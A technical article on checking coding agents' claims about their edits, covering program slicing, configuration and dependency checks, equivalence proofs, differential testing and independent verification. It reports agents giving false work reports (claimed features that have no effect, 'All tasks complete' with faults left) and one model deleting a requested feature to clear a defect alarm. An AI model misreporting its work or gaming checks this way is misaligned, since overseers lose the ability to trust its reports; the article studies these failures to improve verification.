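If edits were spread evenly through a program, nearly a third of them would fall inside an average slice by chance. Finding an edit inside the slice is therefore only weak support for a claim that it changed the output, though there is strong reason to doubt that claim if the edit is outside. Slices from a program's final outputs may be larger than average, because much of the program exists to produce those outputs.

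The study also found that slices became 50% larger when the slicer ignored which call a function would return to, which would bring the average to nearly half the program. Slices made up of whole functions were 33% larger than slices made up of statements. Other refinements, such as removing dead code first or using a more precise points-to analysis, affected slice size at most about a tenth as much. Matching calls with returns is therefore worth the effort in a tool that checks agents' edits.

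Lekssays says that backward slicing can reduce the amount of code by up to 90%, but the average reduction in Binkley and colleagues' study was about two-thirds. A developer can also record which dependences occur in particular runs and follow only those when slicing. This dynamic slice is usually much smaller, but it may leave out an effect that appears only with other input.

### Dependence without influence

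Even a perfect dependence graph can include statements that never change the output. The statement `y = x - x` reads `x`, so the graph has an arrow from `x` to `y`. But `y` is 0 for every finite `x`, so changing `x` from one finite number to another has no effect on `y`.

Weiser makes the same point about a statement that reads `x` and assigns the same value back to it. A tool could leave that statement out of the slice only if it could work out what the statement computes, and data-flow analysis records only which variables a statement reads and writes. A tool could recognise simple cases like `x - x`, but none can always find the smallest slice, because that would require deciding whether any two pieces of code compute the same thing.

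The problem can arise with an ordinary edit. Suppose `fetch` limits its own queries:

```python
def fetch(limit=100):
    return db.query("SELECT id, severity FROM findings LIMIT ?", min(limit, 100))
```

An agent changes the caller to `fetch(limit=20000)` and reports that the page loads up to 20,000 findings. The page still loads at most 100 because the code caps the limit, even though the new number is in the backward slice from the page and the old and new slices differ. Constant propagation could find this fault because both numbers are in the code, but not if the cap came from a settings file that the tool does not read. Running both versions on the same input would show whether the page changes for that input.

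An edit with no dependence path to an output usually cannot change it, but there are exceptions even when the graph contains every call. One occurs when the agent adds an endless loop before the `return` statement, and the loop changes none of the variables that the page uses. The standard slice leaves the loop out, so a tool would report no effect, although the page never arrives. Weiser required the slice to match the original only when the original finishes, because a slicer that also handled endless runs exactly would have to solve the halting problem. Horwitz and Reps mention an alternative, weak control dependence, which accounts for loops that may never end.

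Errors can have the same result. If one row had no `id`, `dedupe` would raise an exception and the visitor would get an error page, even though nothing uses the list it returns. To include this effect, the graph needs a control dependence from the call to the statements after it, because they run only if the call succeeds. If a slicer adds such a dependence for every call that might fail, edit (b) is inside the slice again, and the tool misses the fault.

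### An audit of 25 named modules

In *Real Computation or Merely Naming?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for modules in an existing program that did not influence its output. The program surrounds a language model with 25 modules named after ideas from cognitive science, such as "theory of mind" and "causal reasoning", and its documentation lists these as features. For each module, they examined what it computes, what kind of code it is, whether that value reaches any output, and what side effects it has. A value counted as reaching an output only if it changed the program's control flow or the content it returned. Writing to a log did not count.

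In 18 of the 25 modules, the computed value never reached a production output. Four others contributed only decorative text or unused metadata, such as the prefix "[FIRM]". The remaining three were partial cases:

- A controller computed a set of adjustments and then discarded them.
- A 15-stage pipeline ended in a real call to the language model but ignored seven of its own intermediate results.
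- A command module reported every action as successful if nothing had connected it to the outside world.

Some modules were ordinary unreachable code. Chen and colleagues give names to two less obvious patterns, in which the code runs but does not do what its name suggests.

**Called but inert** code runs but contributes nothing. In one module, the whole body of the method for broadcasting messages was `pass`, Python's instruction to do nothing. Another method in that module was supposed to adjust a balance, but it produced 0.5 for five different inputs.

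Code is **called but content-blind** when it returns a result without reading the information it is supposed to use. The "global workspace" module is named after a theory in which pieces of information compete for attention and the winner is sent to the rest of the system. The module calculated a consciousness score without reading the contents of the modules that were supposed to compete. In a test with 200 different contents, the score was 0.3867 every time.

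Chen and colleagues say these patterns are missing from the dead-code research they surveyed, though the first, at least, is close to what MISRA C calls dead code. They also say that finding content-blind code requires deeper analysis than slicing for one variable. But a backward slice from the consciousness score would leave out the modules' contents if the code never reads them, and summary edges record which of a function's inputs can affect its result.

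Four language-model agents, rather than a slicer, produced the static verdicts. They searched the code with the text-search tool grep and gave one verdict per module, citing line numbers as evidence. Chen and colleagues did not measure how consistently different agents would judge the same module. The audit shows that this kind of defect exists, but not how accurately slicing would detect it.

*How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains that text search does not show which functions call each other or how values move between them. Text search can still work well for other tasks. The paper compares two agents on finding the functions that a bug fix had to change. The agent using text search included all of them in its first five suggestions for 83.2% of the bugs, compared with 59.5% for an agent that navigated a graph. The agents also differed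 in other ways, and finding where to fix a bug is easier to do by name than proving that a value is never used.

Chen and colleagues also ran twelve experiments, eleven on modules of this program and one on a second program. Before collecting the results, they wrote down 61 predictions about what the experiments would show. The results confirmed 53, partly supported two and contradicted five, and one was ambiguous. They had revised the plan for one experiment twice after seeing pilot data.

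None of the eleven experiments contradicted the static verdict on whether its module influences the output. The verdicts on the other 14 modules rest on the agents' searches alone. The 53 confirmed criteria don't measure how accurate the static verdicts are, because many of them concern quality rather than influence. One, for example, was about how often the causal reasoning module correctly identified the direction of cause and effect, which it did half the time, no better than guessing.

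In the most direct test of influence, Chen and colleagues changed the adjustments that the controller discarded, and the output stayed identical to the last bit. They then connected one of the adjustments to the output, and the error on a test task fell by 52%. They had chosen a task that suited the controller and report a single run, so the result shows that the disconnected code could work, but not that it is generally useful.

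They also repaired a planning module that solved only 1 of 36 test tasks. Among other faults, it compared the accumulated cost of a plan with a limit meant for the number of steps, so it gave up too early. Fixing four faults raised the score to 23 tasks, and fixing a fifth raised it to all 36. They had predicted that the first round of repairs would be enough, and this was one of the five criteria that the results contradicted.

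The second program has a fault that slicing would probably miss. It calculates a score for how strongly its parts interact and has a statistical test meant to rule out random noise. The test worked when the researchers ran it separately. In the live program, the code that should apply the test looks up the selected part in a dictionary that lists only two of the four possible parts. The experiment selected an unlisted part, so the code returned without running the test, and the program classified random noise as a connected system. The source code contains a path from the test to that classification, so a slicer would normally report a dependence. To find the fault, a tool would have to compare the names in the dictionary with the names the program can select.

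## Does the change fit the rest of the repository? Checks on configuration, dependencies and interfaces

Suppose an agent makes the size of the findings page configurable. The handler now reads the limit from an environment variable, a named setting that a program receives from the system that starts it:

```python
@app.get("/findings")
def list_findings():
    rows = fetch(limit=int(os.environ["FINDINGS_LIMIT"]))
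    return to_json(rows)
```

The new code is reachable, the handler uses the value, and the backward slice from the page contains it. But if nothing sets `FINDINGS_LIMIT`, Python raises an error on that line and every visitor gets an error page. A tool has to check the program's configuration as well as its code to find this fault.

### Comparing what the code needs with what the project supplies

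Mothukuri and Parizi (2026), in *The Patchwork Problem in LLM-Generated Code*, study new code that looks correct by itself but contradicts another part of the repository. To find such contradictions, they add settings, packages, data fields, files and web addresses to the graphs of the program. A rule then compares two sets and raises an alarm for anything in the first that is missing from the second:

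| Example edit | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| the page reads `FINDINGS_LIMIT` | settings the code reads without a fallback | settings the configuration files declare |
| a new file imports `requests` | packages the code imports | packages on the project's install list |
| new middleware checks that visitors have signed in | middleware the application registers | middleware the page-handling files import |
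| a browser script displays `finding.level` | fields the script reads | fields the server sends (`id` and `severity`) |

Middleware is code that a web framework can run before the function that handles a page.

Much of the work in these checks is reading the many kinds of file that describe a project. *Repository Intelligence Graph* (Cherny-Shahar and Yehudai, 2026) presents a tool that builds a graph of a project's components, tests and packages from its build files. The tool leaves out anything it can't establish or marks it as unknown. Each build system needs its own extractor, and Cherny-Shahar and Yehudai wrote one only for CMake, a common build system for C++. They made the graphs for other build systems by hand.

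### The configuration check, step by step

Suppose the program contains this code:

```python
limit = int(os.environ["FINDINGS_LIMIT"])
database = os.environ["DATABASE_URL"]
if "CACHE_DIR" in os.environ:
    cache = os.environ["CACHE_DIR"]
theme = os.environ.get("THEME", "light")
```

Mothukuri and Parizi's check works as follows:

1. It collects the reads that have no default value. In Python these are the reads with square brackets, so it collects `FINDINGS_LIMIT`, `DATABASE_URL` and `CACHE_DIR` but not `THEME`.
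2. It removes reads that the code guards, either by testing first that the variable exists or by catching the error. This removes `CACHE_DIR`.
3. It lists the variables that the project declares in files such as `.env`, `.env.example` and `docker-compose.yml`. Suppose `.env.example` declares `DATABASE_URL`.
4. It reports every remaining read of an undeclared variable, with the file and line. Here that is `FINDINGS_LIMIT`.

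The check can miss faults at each step. In step 1, it would not collect `int(os.getenv("FINDINGS_LIMIT"))`, which also fails if the variable is missing. In step 3, it accepts a variable listed in `.env.example`, but that file is usually a template, so the variable may still be missing on the server.

A guarded read can also hide an edit that has no effect. Suppose the agent writes `os.environ.get("FINDINGS_LIMIT", 100)` and reports that the page now loads 20,000 findings. If nobody sets the variable, the page works but still loads 100. The check skips this read because a guarded read can't cause a crash. A developer checking an agent's claims should therefore also list guarded reads of undeclared variables.

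### Packages, middleware and field names

The package check skips imports from the language's standard library and from the project itself. It looks up every other import in the project's install list. If a package isn't listed, the check searches for it in the public registry (PyPI for Python, npm for JavaScript). It labels the import "undeclared" if the registry has the package and "hallucinated" if it doesn't.

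A package that a project doesn't declare may still be available because a declared package depends on it. Vangala and Malik (2026), in *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, give the example of a project that lists only `pandas`. Installing `pandas` also installs `numpy` and four other packages. Code that imports `numpy` would therefore run, and a warning that the import will fail would be a false alarm, although relying on another package's dependencies is risky.

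Conversely, a project can list the right package and still fail. The Python package `pyzbar`, which reads barcodes, needs a system library that Python's installer doesn't supply.

Vangala and Malik recorded which files a program opened while it ran, which reveals the packages it loaded. This method can find packages that a scan of import statements misses, but only if they are used in that run. It also does not detect C++ libraries that the compiler builds into the program. Agents listed one such library, `nlohmann_json`, in 65 projects, but it never appeared in the records.

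The middleware rule flags middleware that the application registers but no page-handling file imports. As published, it could raise false alarms, because many frameworks can apply middleware to every page from one central file. Mothukuri and Parizi say that most of the AI-written projects they examined handle authentication centrally.

A separate rule looks for web addresses that lack the access check similar addresses have. It takes each group of at least four addresses for the same resource and finds the group's most common access check. If at least 90% of the group use that check, the rule reports any address that can change or delete data but lacks the check. The rule found nothing in any of the paper's tests, which the paper attributes partly to central authentication.

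For data passed between modules, the check compares field names. It would report the browser script that reads `level` when the server sends `severity`, but it would miss a disagreement about what a field means. For example, *Rebuild Dossier* (2026) describes an application and an agent's rebuild of it that both have a field named `status`, which is a number in the original and a text value from a fixed list in the rebuild.

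### Results from 336 generations and 43 repositories

Mothukuri and Parizi took 60 tasks from ten established open-source repositories in Python and TypeScript. Two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, produced 336 pieces of code for them, with varying amounts of the existing code in the prompt. The tool reported 67 structural failures in 42 of the 336 pieces (12.5%).

They also ran the tool on 43 public repositories written largely or wholly with AI. It made 1,152 findings, spread over 35 of the repositories:

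| Type of finding | 336 generations | 43 repositories |
|---|---|---|
| missing files, return values or data fields | 29 | 270 |
| mismatches between files, including middleware | 18 | 5 |
| undeclared settings | 12 | 148 |
| undeclared or nonexistent packages | 3 | 474 |
| calls into those packages | 3 | 177 |
| other names that do not resolve | 2 | 62 |
| control flow | 0 | 16 |

Type checkers, which check that values are of the kind each function expects, found 2 of the 67 failures. The projects' tests and two security scanners found none, so these checks together missed 65. Mothukuri and Parizi did not try installing the packages, which could have exposed at most the three package failures.

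The 65 are a share of what the study's own tool found. The study doesn't measure how many structural failures the tool missed, or how many the type checkers found that the tool did not.

Tasks that cut across several parts of a program produced about 45 findings per 100 generations, compared with 16 for tasks in one file and 13 for other tasks in several files. Including more code in the prompt did not consistently reduce findings. Prompts containing only the task produced 8 findings per 100 generations, while those that included the files needed for the correct solution produced 25, though none of these were undeclared settings. These comparisons are rough because GPT-4o was the only model to attempt 24 of the tasks, and it did so only with the two shorter kinds of prompt.

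Only 16 of the 1,152 findings in the 43 repositories (1.4%) concerned control flow. They included six duplicate cases in `switch` statements, two endless loops and two pieces of code after a `return`. Textbook dead code was therefore a small part of what the tool found, and would be even if many of the other findings were false alarms. If all the findings about packages, calls into them and unresolved names were excluded, control flow would still account for less than 4% of the rest.

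But the control-flow check could detect only code that is unreachable within its own function. It would miss `export_csv`, which no other function calls, and the unused result of `dedupe`, so the study doesn't show that code without effect is rare.

### How reliable the findings are

Mothukuri and Parizi checked 20 of the 67 failures by hand, those involving settings, packages, calls into missing packages and unresolved names, and judged all 20 to be correct findings. For the other 47, they repeatedly adjusted the detectors to remove patterns of false alarms. They give no measured precision for those 47 or for the 1,152 findings.

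Package findings are especially doubtful because a package's import name can differ from its package name. For example, Python code that needs the package `PyYAML` contains `import yaml`. The paper acknowledges that the check doesn't handle this. One such error can also cause several alarms, since the tool reports each call into a package it considers missing. In the 43 repositories, 651 findings (57%) depended on the package check in this way.

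An earlier version of *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) listed 121 Python package names that all five tested models had supposedly invented. But 26 of these were import names of real packages, and the models had used them correctly. Churilov removed these errors with a published table that matches import names to packages, and a repository check could use the same table.

Mothukuri and Parizi's worked example, the web application hypertropher-app, has a similar problem. The tool reported `@vercel/analytics/next` as a package missing from the install list. Vercel's setup guide gives `@vercel/analytics` as the package to install, and an example on the programming site fullstackrecipes installs that package and then imports from `@vercel/analytics/next`. Because `/next` is a path inside the package, the report is a false alarm if the project lists `@vercel/analytics`.

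Seven of the 11 findings in hypertropher-app concerned four undeclared settings, including the address and public key of its database service, Supabase. But a developer might not supply such settings until deploying the program. Martineau, for example, instructs developers using a Supabase starter project to set both through the hosting service, Vercel. If the owner of hypertropher-app did the same, those alarms are false too. Checking this requires looking at the deployment settings, not just the repository.

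The published totals also conflict. The paper says the two repositories with the most findings are hypertropher-app, with 11, and another project, with 92. The other 33 repositories could then have at most 11 findings each, so all 35 could have at most 466, but the published total is 1,152.

### What newer models get wrong

Churilov tested five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist, close to the 5.2% average for commercial models in 2024. The models answered without searching for packages, so an agent that can search may do better.

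Checking that a package exists in the registry doesn't show that it is the right one or that it is safe. Attackers can register names that models tend to invent. Within about six months, somebody had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, at least one with malware.

Vangala and Malik gave Claude Code, Codex and Gemini Code Assist 50 tasks in each of four languages and ran the results in clean environments. Claude Code succeeded on its first attempt in 96% of JavaScript tasks but 36% of C++ tasks. Of its 32 C++ failures, 28 occurred because the program needed a system library, such as OpenSSL, that wasn't installed. The agent fixed all 28 after seeing the error. A developer can catch these failures by running the program in a clean environment before accepting the agent's report.

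Missing packages may cause fewer failures than the count of 474 suggests. *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)* (2025) examined 95 agent-written projects that failed to run. Missing dependencies caused 10.5% of the failures, while errors in the code caused 52.6%. Some of those code errors, such as wrong assumptions about where files are, also involved the wider project.

Mismatched field names also still occur. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), an application written by Claude Haiku 4.5 required a field named `message`, but the benchmark sent `messages`, so the application rejected the request. Another, written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, omitted the required field `compliant` from every response, on 50 samples in each of three trials. A repository check can find such errors only if the repository describes what the other program sends and expects.

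### Rules that only one project has

Some projects have rules that no general tool includes, for example that database code must not import code for web pages, or that every new command needs a test. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, planted 31 defects in 25 pull requests, many of which broke such rules. Nine free analysis tools with standard settings together found 8 of the defects. CodeAssure, a commercial checker made by Wynter's employer, had each project's rules and found all 31, although for 7 of them it reported only some of the affected lines. The result mainly shows the value of writing the rules down.

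Without a checker, the largest model in the study, Claude Fable 5.1, repaired the defect in 14 of 15 runs when it was visible in the code itself, but in only 13 of 45 when it broke a rule about the project's structure or process. In another 24 of those 45 runs, the model removed the defect by removing the new feature. A check that tests only whether an alarm has gone away would count these runs as successes, so it should also confirm that the requested change is still present.

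An incomplete alarm can also mislead an agent. In one pull request, a function had gained a required parameter that four calls did not supply. CodeAssure reported only one of those calls. The smallest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, fixed only that call in four of five runs, although it had repaired the defect every time without the checker. Pylint, a free tool for Python, found all four calls.

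## Does the program now do what was claimed?

Edit (d) in the web page example is present, reachable and influential, but the page lists the least severe findings first. The agent's report claims "The most severe findings come first." To check that automatically, a developer has to restate it as a property, a precise condition that is either true or false. One candidate is that no row has a lower severity than the row below it:

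```python
all(a["severity"] >= b["severity"] for a, b in zip(rows, rows[1:]))
```

Given two findings with severities 3 and 9, the page shows 3 and then 9, so the property fails and the check correctly raises an alarm. If the agent then adds `reverse=True` to the sort, the property holds for every page, but the claim can still be false. The database query returns up to 100 rows in no particular order, and the handler sorts only those. If the table holds 5,000 findings, the worst one may not appear on the page. To catch this, the property would have to compare the first row's severity with the highest severity in the whole table.

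### Turning a claim into a property

Suppose the agent removes the default value of `fetch`'s limit parameter and reports that "all callers now use the new signature". A signature is a function's name and list of parameters. The property to check is that every call to `fetch` supplies a limit, and a query over the call graph can list the calls that don't. If the program includes the summary page, the query would find `len(fetch())`, which would otherwise fail only when somebody opened that page.

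The query checks less than the claim covers. It misses calls that aren't in the call graph and callers in other repositories, and it accepts a caller that passes the wrong limit.

"This refactoring changes nothing" is a claim of equivalence. Refactoring means reorganising code without changing its behaviour. Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues (2026), in *SCRBench*, call two programs semantically equivalent if they produce the same output for every input. Suppose the agent has repaired edit (b), so that the page uses the list from `dedupe`, and then rewrites the function as a loop:

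```python
def dedupe(rows):
    seen, kept = set(), []
    for row in rows:
        if row["id"] not in seen:
            seen.add(row["id"])
            kept.append(row)
    return kept
```

Both versions return one row per identifier, but the old one keeps the last row with each identifier and the new one keeps the first. If finding 7 appears twice, with severity 3 and then 9, the old page shows 9 and the new page shows 3. If duplicates are always exact copies, the versions are equivalent. To judge equivalence, the developer has to decide which inputs can occur and whether log entries, error messages and response times count as output.

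Checking the claim that "the page loads faster" requires measuring load times. An analysis might show that the new version sends one database query instead of a hundred, but the time saved depends on the machine, the data and what is already in memory. A fair test loads both versions many times on the same machine with the same data. The developer has to choose whether to compare typical or slowest loads, first or repeat visits, and a table of 100 findings or one of 20,000. The claim also implies that the page still shows the same content, which is a separate claim of equivalence.

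A correct proof doesn't show that a program does what was claimed if it proves the wrong property. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*, Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026) prepared 12 pairs of packages, each containing a program and a formal proof. One package in each pair had a defect in the behaviour it modelled or in its assumptions. The proof checker accepted all 24. In one defective package, an added rule skipped an incorrect piece of code and supplied the required result. A language model that audited the packages found all 12 defects and accepted the 12 sound packages. In a separate experiment, agents sometimes proved a claim about a loop only for inputs of zero or less, so the proof didn't cover positive inputs. The risk of proving the wrong property is greatest when the agent writes the property itself.

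### Proving that an edit has no effect

Optimising compilers simplify code, so two different source texts can become the same machine code. *Trivial Compiler Equivalence*, by Papadakis, Jia and colleagues, presents a test based on this, which compiles both versions and compares the results. If the compiled programs are identical, the edit has not changed what the program does, given the same settings and data.

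The compiled-code comparison was designed for mutation testing, in which a tool makes small deliberate changes to a program and checks whether any test fails. Some of the changed copies, or mutants, behave exactly like the original, so no test can tell them apart. According to *Freeing Testers from Polluting Test Objectives* (2017), the comparison identifies 30% of these equivalent mutants. *Detecting Trivial Mutant Equivalences via Compiler Optimisations* reports that it proved 7.4% of all C mutants and 5.7% of all Java mutants equivalent to the original.

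If the compiled code is identical before and after a coding agent's edit, that confirms a claim that the program's behaviour did not change and refutes a claim that it did. If the compiled code differs, the behaviour may still be the same, because the method misses about 70% of equivalent mutants. The rate for agents' edits may differ, since a mutant usually changes only one small thing. The build must also be repeatable, because a date stored in the compiled file would make two identical programs look different. The method is less useful for Python, whose standard compiler does little optimisation and would keep the useless call to `dedupe`.

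A solver can prove equivalence in cases where the compiled code differs. An equivalence checker translates both versions into formulas over the same inputs, then uses the solver to search for an input that makes their outputs differ. If the solver finds one, the developer has a concrete example of the difference. If it proves that none exists, the versions are equivalent for the inputs that the formulas cover.

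Slicing could not settle the case in which an agent raised the caller's limit from 100 to 20,000 but `fetch` capped it. If the cap is $c$, the solver has to satisfy this condition:

$$\min(100, c) \neq \min(20000, c)$$

If the code sets $c$ to 100, there is no solution, so the edit has no effect. If $c$ comes from a settings file, the solver can treat it as unknown and return a value such as 101. The edit then matters only if the cap is above 100, which the developer can look up.

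Loops are harder, because each repetition adds to the formula. Bounded model checkers unroll every loop a fixed number of times and don't examine longer runs. With a bound of ten, the checker would miss a fault that appears only on the eleventh repetition. *VIVERRA* (Wu, Klopfenstein and colleagues, 2026) uses these checkers on C programs written by a language model and labels each verified property with its bound. Before the check, the language model lowers the program's loop limits to fit the bound. The guarantee therefore covers the reduced program, which may differ from the one the developer receives.

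### Running both versions on the same inputs

Running the old and new versions and comparing their output is often easier. For the findings page, a tool would restore the same database contents before each run, request the page from each version and compare the responses.

A repeatable difference in behaviour shows that the edit had an effect, but not that the effect was wanted. *DeepDiff* (2026) describes a tool that compares programs before and after a security fix. The tool flagged some of the developers' correct fixes because the developers had deliberately changed the behaviour on harmless inputs too. It supplies the input that exposed each difference, so a developer can judge whether the change was intended.

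The comparison can only reveal differences that its inputs trigger. A fuzzer automatically generates large numbers of inputs. *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) used one to test whether language models preserve behaviour when they simplify or speed up short Python programs. Six models produced 4,368 rewrites, of which 3,538 ran without compilation errors or timeouts. The researchers ran each rewrite and its original on 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs and rejected the rewrite if any output differed.

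Between 19% and 35% of each model's rewrites changed the program's behaviour, although the instructions allowed a model to return the code unchanged if it couldn't rewrite it safely. Of the 933 faulty rewrites, 202 (about 22%) passed all the existing tests. Most of the six models are old, and GPT-4o was the best of them, so current agents may do better. The finding about tests depends less on the models' age, since a test collection with about 21 tests per problem missed almost the same share of faults as one with three.

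Such a comparison takes work to set up because random inputs are often invalid. For this study, GPT-4 inferred which inputs each program accepts, and people checked the results. *DIFUZZI* (2026) presents a tool that automates more of the process, which took substantial manual effort in three earlier studies.

### Comparing differences with the stated intent

Most pull requests are meant to change something, so reporting every difference would produce many false alarms. Pradel (2025), in *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle*, presents Testora, which compares each difference with what the pull request says it is for:

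1. A language model reads the title, description and diff, then writes up to 40 short programs that use the changed functions, half for normal use and half for unusual cases.
2. Testora runs each program on the old and new versions. It discards programs that fail on both, and differences that disappear on a second run.
3. A language model judges each remaining difference. Testora raises an alarm only if the difference is noteworthy, repeatable and unintended, and if the program used public functions with legal inputs.

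One pull request for the scientific library SciPy was supposed to let an entropy function accept more kinds of array. But it changed the function's result for the same 14 numbers from 2.3588 to 2.5285, and the developers merged it without noticing.

Across four Python libraries, Testora found 19 regressions (faults in behaviour that used to work) and 11 pull requests that fixed a bug without mentioning it. Pradel reported 13 of the regressions, and the developers confirmed 10. At least four of the 19 came from pull requests meant to make the code faster, so measuring only speed would have made those changes look successful.

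Pradel tested the judging step on 164 differences, 25 of them unintended. With GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, the step caught 60% of the unintended differences, and 58% of its alarms were correct. When the model answered only the question about intent, it caught 91% of the unintended differences, but only 24% of its alarms were correct.

Testora would miss edits (b) and (c) because they produce no difference for it to judge. Treating the absence of a difference as an alarm would not work either. Testora found differences in only 100 of a batch of 525 pull requests. The others included changes that should have had no visible effect, and the generated programs may have missed the effects of some others. Depending on the library, only 52–81% of the generated programs ran any of the changed lines.

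Le-Cong, Le and colleagues (2026), in *PatchGuru*, address this gap. A language model turns the pull request's stated intent into assertions, which are conditions that a program checks as it runs. The assertions describe what should stay the same, what should change and what should be new. For two of the web page claims, they might look like this:

```python
rows = [{"id": 7, "severity": 3}, {"id": 7, "severity": 3},
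        {"id": 9, "severity": 8}]
old, new = old_page(rows), new_page(rows)
assert len(old) == 3 and len(new) == 2   # claim (b)
assert new[0]["severity"] == 8           # claim (d)
```

`old_page` and `new_page` run the two versions of the handler on test data and return the rows shown. Both conditions are false because the new page still has three rows and starts with severity 3. The assertion for claim (b) requires the output to change, so it detects an edit that has no effect.

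A pull request for the Python library Marshmallow shows the same advantage. The change was meant to make the library accept file addresses without a host name. It worked for `file://` addresses but not for `FILE://` ones. Both versions rejected the upper-case form, so Testora found no difference, but PatchGuru's assertion failed.

Le-Cong and colleagues ran both tools on 400 merged pull requests that each changed a single function. PatchGuru produced working assertions for 336 of them and raised 39 alarms, of which 24 were correct (62%). Testora raised 22 alarms, of which 7 were correct (32%). Testora used a newer model here than in Pradel's test, but the two results are not directly comparable because the pull requests were different and Pradel measured the accuracy of the judging step on a prepared set of differences.

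In 7 of PatchGuru's 24 correct alarms, the new behaviour was desirable and the description was wrong. For example, one description for the data library pandas listed a new way to select data but omitted that it worked only for data with an integer index. Maintainers might not mind, but this is a false claim for someone checking a work report. Of the 15 false alarms, 8 came from unrealistic inputs. PatchGuru also treats the old version as correct, so it might miss a fault that the agent had promised to fix if the pull request described it poorly.

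### What passing tests establish

A work report often cites passing tests. *ADAPT* (2026) points out that a test provides no information about what the change did if it also passes on the old version. A more useful test fails on the old version and passes on the new one. A developer can look for such tests by running the agent's new tests against the old code. But a test that calls `export_csv` directly would also fail on the old version, where the function doesn't exist, and pass on the new one, even though users still can't export anything.

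If a coverage tool shows that no test runs a changed line, the passing tests provide no evidence about it. According to *Change And Cover* (2026), changed code can remain untested even in projects with extensive test suites. A passing test that does run the line is still weak evidence that the change works, because the test may not check the result. For example, any test that loads the findings page runs the useless call to `dedupe`.

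Mutation testing measures whether the tests check results. A tool could reverse the sort order in edit (d) and run the tests again. If they all pass, none of them checks the order. The mutation score is the share of such planted faults that make at least one test fail. In Le-Cong and colleagues' experiment, the projects' own tests scored 0.58, PatchGuru's assertions 0.70, and the two together 0.81.

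A developer can also delete the agent's edit and rerun the tests. If the tests still pass without `dedupe(rows)`, either the edit has no effect or no test checks for duplicates. Both explanations were common in the over-editing experiment, in which researchers undid agents' edits piece by piece.

Three cases from Yang and colleagues show how a claim can be false although real tests passed.

In case r5362, the user wanted a list of saved sessions for a branch, without those that already belonged to the main branch. The agent added a step to filter them out, the tests passed, and the report described the filter as working. But when the newest commit contained a saved checkpoint, the code returned before collecting the main branch's sessions. The filter then had nothing to compare with and was switched off.

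In case r7156, the task was to give database tables the same indexes whether the program created, rebuilt or recovered them. Two tests comparing the indexes passed, and the agent reported "All tasks complete." But if a table's primary or foreign key already combined several columns, the code returned before checking the indexes, so the table could remain without them.

In case r5260, a plugin for the coding tool OpenCode had been hanging at startup. The agent rebuilt it and tested its initialization with a mock client, a simple stand-in for the real program. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but it hung on the user's next attempt.

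To find early returns like those in r5362 and r7156, a tool would search the control-flow graph for a path from the start of the function to its end that avoids the promised step. The tool should warn about any such path, but the warning would be false if skipping the step were correct in that case. The graph would have helped less in r5260, where the test left out the services the plugin depended on. The agent needed to start the plugin inside OpenCode.

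### Checking usefulness without a correct answer

Sometimes nobody knows the correct output in advance. *Unsupervised Tool Evolution for Coding Agents in Data-Lake Analytics* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers agents that answer questions from thousands of loosely organised data files. In its system, TEAL, other agents write tools for the answering agent, such as a searchable catalogue of the files. A new tool can pass its own tests and still be useless because the answering agent ignores it.

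TEAL therefore reruns the questions that prompted the new or changed tool and applies three checks:

- The answering agent must call the tool. If it doesn't, TEAL rewrites the instructions for using the tool and tries again before rejecting it.
- The agent must still produce an answer, and it may take only a limited number of extra steps.
- If the answer has changed, another language model compares the records of both runs. The tool fails this check only if the evidence favours the old answer.

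TEAL keeps the tool if at least one rerun passes all three checks. The check that the agent called the tool is a run-time test of reachability and needs no model judgement. But the procedure is lenient. A tool can pass even if the agent calls it and reaches the same answer without saving any steps, so passing does not prove that the tool helped.

Despite that weakness, the finished tool collections raised the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet 5 by 9.3 percentage points on one benchmark and 21.7 on another, with a limit of 15 steps per question. Yang, Liu and colleagues also report that using these checks to choose tools worked as well as using the correct answers.

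### When different checks disagree

A claim such as "the code is now safe" can seem true or false depending on the check. Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Safety*, compared 7,223 C++ programs written by three open-weight language models with 1,695 written by people for the same 851 programming-contest tasks. The table gives the share of programs in which each check reported a problem:

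| Check | Language models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Static warnings (cppcheck) | 34–46%, depending on the model | 45% |
| Static warnings (clang-tidy) | 28–34%, depending on the model | 59% |
| Errors while running | 9.3% | 2.6% |
| Bounded model checking, where it reached a verdict | 57% | 60% |

Sanitizers detected the run-time errors by adding checks for memory errors and arithmetic overflow that run with the program. The models' code was clearly worse on this measure, with about twice the odds of an error even after allowing for the task and the share of tests passed. The models' code looked as good as the human code or better when judged by static warnings. Most of the cppcheck findings concerned code quality, and longer programs received more of them.

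The bounded model checker's results also slightly favoured the models' code, but it reached a verdict on only 39.9% of the programs. It ran out of time on 3,036 and could not parse 2,315. It also checked the programs on inputs that the contest rules exclude, so some of the errors it found could never occur in a valid run.

Passing every test did not rule out run-time errors either. Sanitizers reported errors in 14 of the 764 model-written programs that passed all their tests (1.8%) and in 27 of the 748 human-written ones (3.6%). The ranking is reversed here, probably because only 19% of the models' programs passed, compared with 75% of the human-written ones. The three models are small by current standards, so the figures don't describe the agents that developers use now.

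In 99 programs, the model checker found no violation but the sanitizers reported an error. One of these programs counts how many subtractions it takes to reduce a number to zero. The model checker examined only ten repetitions of each loop, but on three of the eight test inputs the loop ran more than two billion times and the counter overflowed.

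## What makes a check independent of the agent

A check on an agent's claims is useful only if it can be right when the agent is wrong. Four requirements make that more likely:

- The check examines the code itself, not the agent's report about it.
- Its errors have different causes from the agent's errors.
- The agent cannot edit its rules, its results or its suppressions (instructions to ignore particular warnings).
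- Nobody has trained or prompted the agent to satisfy it.

A check can meet some of these and fail others. Liveness analysis raises an alarm on edit (b) in the web page example because nothing reads the list that `dedupe` returns. It works from the code, so the function's name doesn't affect it. But the absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence if the agent ran the analysis and summarised the result, could switch off the rule, or had instructions to keep editing until the alarm disappeared.

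### Examining the code instead of the report

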